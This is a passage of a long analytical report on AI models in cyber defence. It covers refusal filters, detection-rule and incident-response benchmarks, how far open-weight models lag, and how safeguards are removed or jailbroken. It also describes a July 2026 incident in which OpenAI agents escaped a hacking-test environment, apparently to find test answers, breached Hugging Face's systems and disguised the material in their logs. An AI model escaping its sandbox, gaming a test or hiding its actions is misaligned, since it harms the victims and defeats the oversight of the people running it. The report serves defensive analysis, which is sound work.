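Opus 5.5's refusals were also uneven. Saebo and colleagues named the files to inspect and asked for a structured answer in 190 of the analysis requests. The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 accepted at least 147 of these but at most 74 of the other 240. The two groups contain different mixes of software, so the wording may not explain the difference.

For the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model, rather than from the model's own training. This makes the problem easier to fix, because a provider can adjust a filter, or apply a different one to certain customers, without retraining the model.

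Permissive models help attackers for the same reason they help defenders. On the requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, the open-weight models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe ones and 59–64% of the risky ones, while the five strict models succeeded at none of the risky ones. The study ran each request once, used different harnesses for different developers' models, and tested work on software flaws rather than intrusion logs.

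### What a filter can learn from the text

Intrusions are rare among the things people ask about, which makes even an accurate filter wrong most of the time it blocks something. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, of which 1% are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Requests | Blocked |
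|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 |
| Legitimate | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 blocked requests (16%) are malicious. Most legitimate users would hardly notice the filter, since it lets 95% of their requests through.

Suppose that 500 of the legitimate requests come from incident responders who paste in the attacker's own commands while investigating a break-in, so their text looks just like an attacker's. The filter blocks 95% of these too, or 475 requests. This raises the rate of wrongful blocking across all legitimate requests only from 5% to about 5.5%. The responders would notice that the service had become almost useless to them, but a provider that watches the overall rate could easily miss it.

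If the text of responders' and attackers' requests doesn't differ, better training on that text can't help a filter tell the two groups apart. If the provider relaxes the filter until half of the responders get an answer, half of the attackers will too.

A stated purpose is weak evidence of intent, since an attacker can type it too. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three frontier models refused a request and then complied with the same request under a different preamble. Saebo and colleagues added a short paragraph of context to 50 of their tasks, such as a claim to be doing coursework or testing a client's system. Three of five models hardly reacted. Opus 5.5 became more restrictive, and its acceptance of safe requests fell from 53% to 37% with the coursework claim. GPT-5.6 Terra,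 an older OpenAI model, became less restrictive, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 55% to 21% with the same claim.

Evidence of identity helps because it is harder to fake. Suppose the provider checks some customers in advance, as trusted-access programmes do, and exempts their requests from the filter. Suppose also that these verified accounts send 80% of the responders' requests and 1% of the malicious ones, because some accounts are stolen or obtained by deception.

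| | Text alone | Text and verified identity |
|---|---|---|
| Responders' requests answered, of 500 | 25 | 405 |
| Malicious requests answered, of 1,000 | 50 | about 60 |

The provider now answers sixteen times as many responders' requests and about ten more malicious ones. If attackers controlled the source of 10% of malicious requests instead of 1%, about 145 would get through. The value of the scheme therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain or steal a verified account. The scheme also doesn't help a victim who applies for an account only after finding the intruder.

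Linder and colleagues instead propose judging requests by how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how much it would help defenders. Explaining a command that an intruder has already run generally helps an attacker less than writing a new one would, so a filter built this way could allow much of an investigator's work even though the input is full of attack code. But people would still disagree about which answers are too risky. In CyberDualEval, pairs of experts put the same proof of concept on opposite sides of the risk threshold about 18% of the time. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can split a dangerous job into small requests that each look harmless.

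### Writing rules to detect an attack

Defenders need a model that does the work well, as well as one that accepts their requests. The broadest recent comparison, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 19 open-weight and 7 closed models write detection rules, which search an organisation's logs for signs of an attack and alert an analyst. The models were given reports on intrusions and access to logs from emulated attacks. For each of 50 tasks, the model had to identify the behaviour the report described, find the log tables that recorded it, query them and write a rule. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the final rule counts for 65% of the score.

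| Model | Access | Score | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open weights | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open weights | 0.68 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 0.66 | $13 |

GLM-5.2, in the last row, is the model that Hugging Face used in July. It came close to the best closed models here.

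Garg and colleagues claim only that open models match closed ones. Another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which would put it third, and the differences among the leaders are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers work at a security company. They didn't test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the newer closed models in CyberDualEval, so parity with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold for those models.

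The result also depends on how many messages the models are allowed. The benchmark normally allows 70 per task, and a model that runs out scores zero for the task, even if it has completed some of the steps. When Garg and colleagues raised the limit to 300, the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had run out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, rose by about 0.11. The higher limit is the fairer test for someone choosing a model to write rules over the following week. During an attack, however, a model that needs many more steps may finish too late, and the scores don't include how many minutes each model took.

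### Malware, alerts and compromised machines

Evidence on malware analysis is older. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, has 609 multiple-choice questions about logs from real malware run on an isolated machine, and 588 about published reports on attackers. A model had to choose every correct option and no wrong one. Open and closed models from five developers got 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the others right, well above the 2% or less expected from guessing. Larger and newer models tended to do better, but reasoning at length before answering helped less than it does in mathematics or coding. The tests predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Meta's Llama models also helped write the questions, which may have favoured Llama.

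Investigators rarely have a list of answers to choose from. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real investigation because it gives agents 7,542 questions and a database with 57 tables of security logs. For each question, the agent starts from one piece of evidence and has to find another linked to it, sometimes through several steps.

*SecRespond*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), is the test closest to the work done after a break-in. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models. The team attacked ten machines with methods resembling those in 372 real cases, then gave 23 models copies of the disks and the alerts from a security product. Each model had to reconstruct the intrusion and propose a repair. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, scored highest at 72.4%, but no model found and fixed everything on any machine.

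The models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, by almost 35 percentage points for GPT-5.5. On average, they scored 75% at identifying the intrusion but only 59% at finding how the intruder could keep or regain access. A responder who relied on a model's report might remove the visible malware but leave the intruder a way back in. For now, a person has to check even the best model's work, whether or not its weights are published.

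Alert triage comes earlier, when an analyst decides which warnings deserve attention. The 2026 benchmark study *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested four models on 135 alerts, some real and some false. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and still caught most of the real attacks. Only one of the four models had open weights, which is too few to conclude much about openness. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) made the task more realistic by giving the agent a single alert and having it search a live log system for evidence.

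Security companies report more dramatic results for open models. CrowdStrike says it fine-tuned a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model to turn plain-language questions into queries in CrowdStrike's own log-search language. It reports that 96% of the queries were valid, a better result than the closed models it tested, though a valid query can still miss an intrusion. According to Nvidia, a later Nemotron-based model was more accurate than leading frontier models in CrowdStrike's internal tests, at 99% lower cost. Both companies belong to the alliance that promotes open models, and outsiders would need the test data to check these claims. Still, a small model trained on a company's own data could plausibly beat a general one at a narrow, repetitive job.

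### Staged attacks and changing filters

Most of these benchmarks use staged attacks, which are easier to score because the researchers know what happened. In a real investigation, investigators have no known answer to check their findings against, some logs may be missing, and the intruder may still be active. SecRespond includes ordinary activity and traces that the attacker tried to erase, but its disks are static copies, so nothing changes while the model works.

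Refusal rates also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6 of the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept in CyberDualEval, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, refused all 157. Testing the hosted service on a few old attack logs every month would reveal such a change before an emergency.

### The cost of a private copy

The prices in the table of detection scores are what commercial hosts charge, and these hosts spread the cost of their machines over many users. A team that wants to keep its logs to itself needs its own machines. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to the news site Forkast. At one byte each, these take up 744 gigabytes, so the team would need at least ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more memory for the logs it wants to analyse. GLM-5.2 uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation, but all of them have to be in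 memory for it to run at a useful speed.

Smaller models may be good enough for part of the work. Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, would fit on one such chip at the same precision and scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 at writing detection rules. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) likewise found that smaller models did as well as larger ones on many tasks involving audit logs.

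A small model may be unable to process enough evidence at once. The malware reports in the CyberSOCEval benchmark can be up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, or about 32,000 when shortened. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives no results for the malware part of the benchmark because its models were trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time.

A team that buys the hardware also pays for it between incidents, although it can use the machines for everyday triage. Sending the work to a company that hosts an open-weight model is cheaper, but the stolen passwords then leave the organisation, and the host may apply its own filter, as MiMo's host did.

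## Tests of how far open models lag and how long their safeguards last

GLM-5.2 came close to the best closed models at writing detection rules, but it was months behind them at attacking systems. That lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same attacking ability. Once a capable model is public, its built-in safeguards help only if they withstand attempts to remove them.

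### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better.

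Epoch AI defined "clearly better" statistically. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is easy for open models to meet. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On the stricter test, it was at least five months behind on the day of its release, and the lag grew every day until a better open model appeared. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the lag on release days, and a defender who wants to know when a capability first becomes downloadable needs the release-day lag.

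Other estimates of general capability are similar. The browser maker Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

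### The lag in attacking ability

General scores can hide differences between skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber capability on its own, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The short tasks included finding a weakness in a website and working out what a compiled program does. In the simulated networks, a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

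AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the cyber frontier even then. The four-to-seven-month range therefore understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

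AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall there because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 came out in July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which tests models on building exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

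These results show that a downloadable model can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold. They don't show how well it would do against a real company, because the simulated network has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a path to the end.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cyber benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits.

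| Source | Open model | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | General capability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
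| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Each organisation uses its own tests and its own rule for deciding when a model has caught up, so a difference of a month or two between their figures means little.

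### Public benchmarks flatter open models

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, and that its four-month estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of benchmark and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from poor setup by the companies hosting the open models for the private tests, which can lower the models' scores.

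CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 61%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The two benchmarks involve different kinds of work, so GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at rewriting programs.

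A change to a widely quoted ranking had a larger effect. In October the company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that tests that were private or had hidden answers made up 60% of the score. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, says that the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. That comparison counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot hadn't yet published its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so hidden answers explain only part of the change.

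Open models still rank first in some individual tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November the security company A Security had seven models look for flaws planted in web applications, which were newly built so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, as did the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each application had 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is one flaw per application. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic.

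### Why months matter more than rank

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 was half a year behind on the broader cyber index, so closed access may still hold some capabilities back.

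Rank also doesn't show how long the lag is. An open model in second place could be a month or a year behind the leader, and the difference matters greatly to a hospital that takes six months to install a fix.

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. In April 2026 it tested two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, downloadable equivalents would arrive between August and November, but AISI warns against such forecasts because past lags don't show whether open models will repeat a sudden jump.

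Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3 suggest that the forecast was roughly right for one of the two models, GPT-5.5. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, claims more than double GLM-5.2's performance on exploitation benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the later joint assessment, so double would be about 43–48%. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%. If an independent test confirmed Z.ai's claim, an open model would have matched GPT-5.5, but not Mythos Preview, at building exploits after about four months.

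Published fixes can shorten the preparation time by revealing the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in Firefox's code but hadn't yet reached users. So even an open model that couldn't have found a flaw itself may be able to exploit it before users get the update.

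The cost of hardware affects attackers too. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, which predates the October rebuild of the Intelligence Index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader on that index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The published lag therefore understates how far behind an attacker is if they use only one private machine, but not if they rent computers. Renting is also cheap for open models. At list prices, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

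The lag could also grow. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months, because the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips elsewhere in Asia and American developers had made their models harder to copy through distillation. This is only a projection, but it shows that the time defenders have depends on trade policy and a few companies' release schedules, neither of which a hospital can plan around.

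### Refusals in downloaded models

Trained refusals are the only guardrail certain to come with every copy of an open model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 openly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its guardrails). But it never refused in ten tasks where testers asked it to build an exploit step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

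Safeguards offered even less resistance in the other 2026 tests. AISI reports that they barely hindered its tests of open models. Kimi K3 attempted all the offensive work in the joint assessment despite its safeguards.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because its testers changed only their prompts. Someone with the weights can also change the model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. The price for a much larger model will differ, but the attacker has to pay it only once and can then share the altered copy for free. A test of refusals therefore shows how an unmodified model responds to careless or casual users, but provides very little evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

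### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can train refusals away, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. The filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of that subject and equally well on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

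The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had survived. To restore the knowledge, an attacker would need to collect a large specialised dataset and know how to use it, whereas removing refusals takes little data or expertise.

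Filtering leaves a serious gap because the model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who relies on the model's memory much more than it hinders an expert who already has the papers. The experiment also used models about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, and it measured answers to test questions rather than success at making anything.

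In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford later tested how model size affects the filtering of training data. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. It was still far smaller than the leading open models, so the trend is encouraging but unproven at their size.

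I doubt that filtering would work as well for hacking. Knowledge about biological threats is fairly separate from other knowledge, but to find and exploit software flaws, a model mostly needs to be very good at programming. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, that all its gains came from later training, and that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as that training expanded. To prevent this, a developer would probably have to give up some of the coding skill that customers want.

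### Making refusals harder to remove

Other researchers accept that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to build refusals that survive further training. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their refusals held through thousands of training steps. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test conditions could make the protection collapse.

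Their finding exposed a weakness in such tests, which show only that a safeguard survived a particular list of attacks when an attacker could try others. *TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain and colleagues, tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searches for the strongest settings of each, which makes the list longer and the comparison fairer. It can identify defences that fail and rank those that remain. A safeguard that survives all nine could still fail during the years that a downloaded copy may stay in use.

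### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that their safeguards would fail and tested how dangerous the models would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking, then compared it with other models.

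The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it wasn't a substantial advance on them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This design is more useful than a test of refusals because it doesn't depend on the safeguards. Its result is still an estimate of what one skilled team could achieve with mid-2025 methods. Attackers may later find better methods or combine the model with tools that didn't exist at the time. The company that wanted to release the model also ran the study.

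The comparison with o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but it was out of date within six months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3, while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148.2. A developer making the same argument today needs a new baseline and a new test.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai and its security partners spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3's safety before Z.ai published the weights. That is short compared with the time many organisations need to install a fix.

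The 2026 government evaluations don't fill the gap left by OpenAI's study, because they tested the models only as released. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and AISI didn't try to train the open models to be better attackers. This may make little difference for cyber tasks, which the models rarely refused. But GLM-5.2 did refuse some biology requests, so an altered copy could be considerably more helpful in biology than CAISI's scores suggest.

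### The effort needed to defeat hosted guardrails

Safeguards on closed models also fail, but the best of them have become harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. They needed about 10 minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the second. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the improvement applied only to some models and some kinds of request.

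Anthropic has published test results for the filters around its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the test questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of the challenge within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and blocks about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over 1,700 hours of testing, Anthropic found that it gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

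Hours of failed attempts are weak evidence that a safeguard will stop the next attacker, who may have a better idea. In February 2026, AISI researchers published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes an automated method that defeated both Anthropic's filters and one that OpenAI used for GPT-5. When software can search for jailbreaks, the hours experts spend are no longer a good measure of how hard a safeguard is to break. The method needed a very large number of requests, many of which the filters flagged. The researchers concluded that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

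A provider that notices such a pattern can close the account and block the jailbreak, which may then stop working within days, whereas an altered copy of an open model keeps working. Tests that count the hours until the first success don't measure this difference. They also rely on the assumption that someone at the company is watching, and they don't show how quickly the company responds.

### From test scores to a laboratory bench

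All of these tests measure what a model can produce on a computer. Causing biological harm also requires physical work, and models' scores may be weak evidence of whether a beginner could do it. AISI reports that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60% by the end of 2025.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work, rather than only answer questions about it. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus.

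Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of those without finished the core sequence of tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

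The percentages for the full sequence correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with language models nearly doubling the completion rate or greatly reducing it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It can't rule out a modest benefit, which could matter if many people tried. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked.

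The trial also didn't compare open and closed access. Its results are relevant to open weights mainly because models of the level it studied have since become downloadable. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had been out for about a month. On Epoch AI's index, it scored higher than o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, three of the leading closed models at the time of the trial.

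## The Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful complement to controlled tests because both the victim and the company whose agents attacked it have published detailed accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards got out of their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers.

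### The weekend before anyone cut off the intruder

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company says this triage flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. It doesn't name the model used or say whether its weights were open.

Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their severity in time. One of the fixes in the 16 July disclosure is an alert that "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests that an earlier alert failed to page anyone, though Hugging Face doesn't say so outright. Most of the attack took place over a weekend.

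The delay mattered because the intrusion moved quickly. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a Hugging Face server first leaked internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, after its security team had cut off network access.

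The agents therefore had almost 58 hours, and they had gained their most powerful access by early Sunday. Someone who got an urgent call on Saturday afternoon might have prevented much of the damage by disconnecting the affected machines, which doesn't require a language model. A working pager would probably have helped Hugging Face more during the emergency than a better or more permissive model.

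### Refusals, and the move to GLM-5.2

After discovering the break-in, the team first tried to use frontier models behind commercial APIs to find out what the intruder had done. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

The first disclosure did not name the models or their developers. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the July timeline identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". As noze summarises the complaint, the guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

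The phrase "a large part" suggests that the Claude models accepted some of the work, but Hugging Face hasn't published the requests or counted the refusals, so outsiders can't tell how much they accepted or whether rewording the rest would have helped. Press reports described the finding more broadly than the evidence supports. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, for example, reported that leading American models had declined the task, but the only two models that Hugging Face is known to have named come from a single developer.

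The difference matters because refusal rates vary widely between developers. In CyberDualEval, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the requests for analysis, while GPT-6 Astra refused hardly any. Those are newer models and the requests concerned software flaws, so the results don't show that an OpenAI model would have read Hugging Face's logs in July. CNA reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block cyber work, and that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older Anthropic model.

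The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in mid-June. Fortune (2026) repeated reports that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but CAISI's tests put it about six months behind. If CAISI is right, a model well behind the frontier was good enough for this investigation, so the team's problem with the Claude models was getting them to do the work at all.

Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in roughly four bits, which reduces the number of AI chips needed to hold it from ten to about six. Most organisations keep far fewer than that in reserve. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and it had the machines and people who knew how to set one up quickly. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for smaller victims. Hugging Face hasn't reported trying a model of that size.

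### What the investigators got from the logs

The team had an unusually good record to work from. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation of how it matched these logs with records from its own platform. The matching produced a list of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the team sorted into about 6,280 groups.

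| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

GLM-5.2 analysed the intruder's own logs, which most victims never see. Without them, the reconstruction would have had more gaps.

Hugging Face ran language-model agents over the whole log. They rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and extracted indicators of compromise (traces, such as addresses and file names, that help others recognise the same intruder). They also separated real damage from decoys, which was a large job because, as Forlini reports, most of the 17,600 actions failed.

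GLM-5.2 also decoded most of the material the agents had disguised. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team could find after working out the disguise. This is probably the most useful result of the analysis, because a team can't revoke a stolen password unless it knows the password was taken.

The company says it did in hours what would usually take days. It hasn't published how long each part took or compared the work with the same analysis done by hand. The claim is still plausible, because at one minute per action, one person would need about 293 hours to read the log, and a team of ten would need nearly four working days. The time saving applies to the first analysis, which was ready by 16 July. The full timeline, produced with help from OpenAI, came out 11 days later.

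Speed is only useful if the results are right, and Hugging Face doesn't give an error rate. The SecRespond tests are a reason for caution. The intruder also produced thousands of lines of fake log text, which could mislead a person or a model.

OpenAI's report provides a partial check because it draws on separate records. It confirms the main course of the attack, including the agents' interest in test solutions. The published accounts differ slightly on details. Hugging Face's timeline lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, while a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, a security nonprofit, counted three partial datasets on the same day. OpenAI's report also lists four private code repositories that the agents downloaded and 41 production machines on which they ran code.

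The two companies also differ on whether the agents changed source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI reports that the agents changed a private repository and proposed merging the change into the main code. It says the change was never merged or released, and that the branch containing it was deleted. Both accounts may be right if the review covered only the code that remained afterwards.

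### Keeping the credentials in-house

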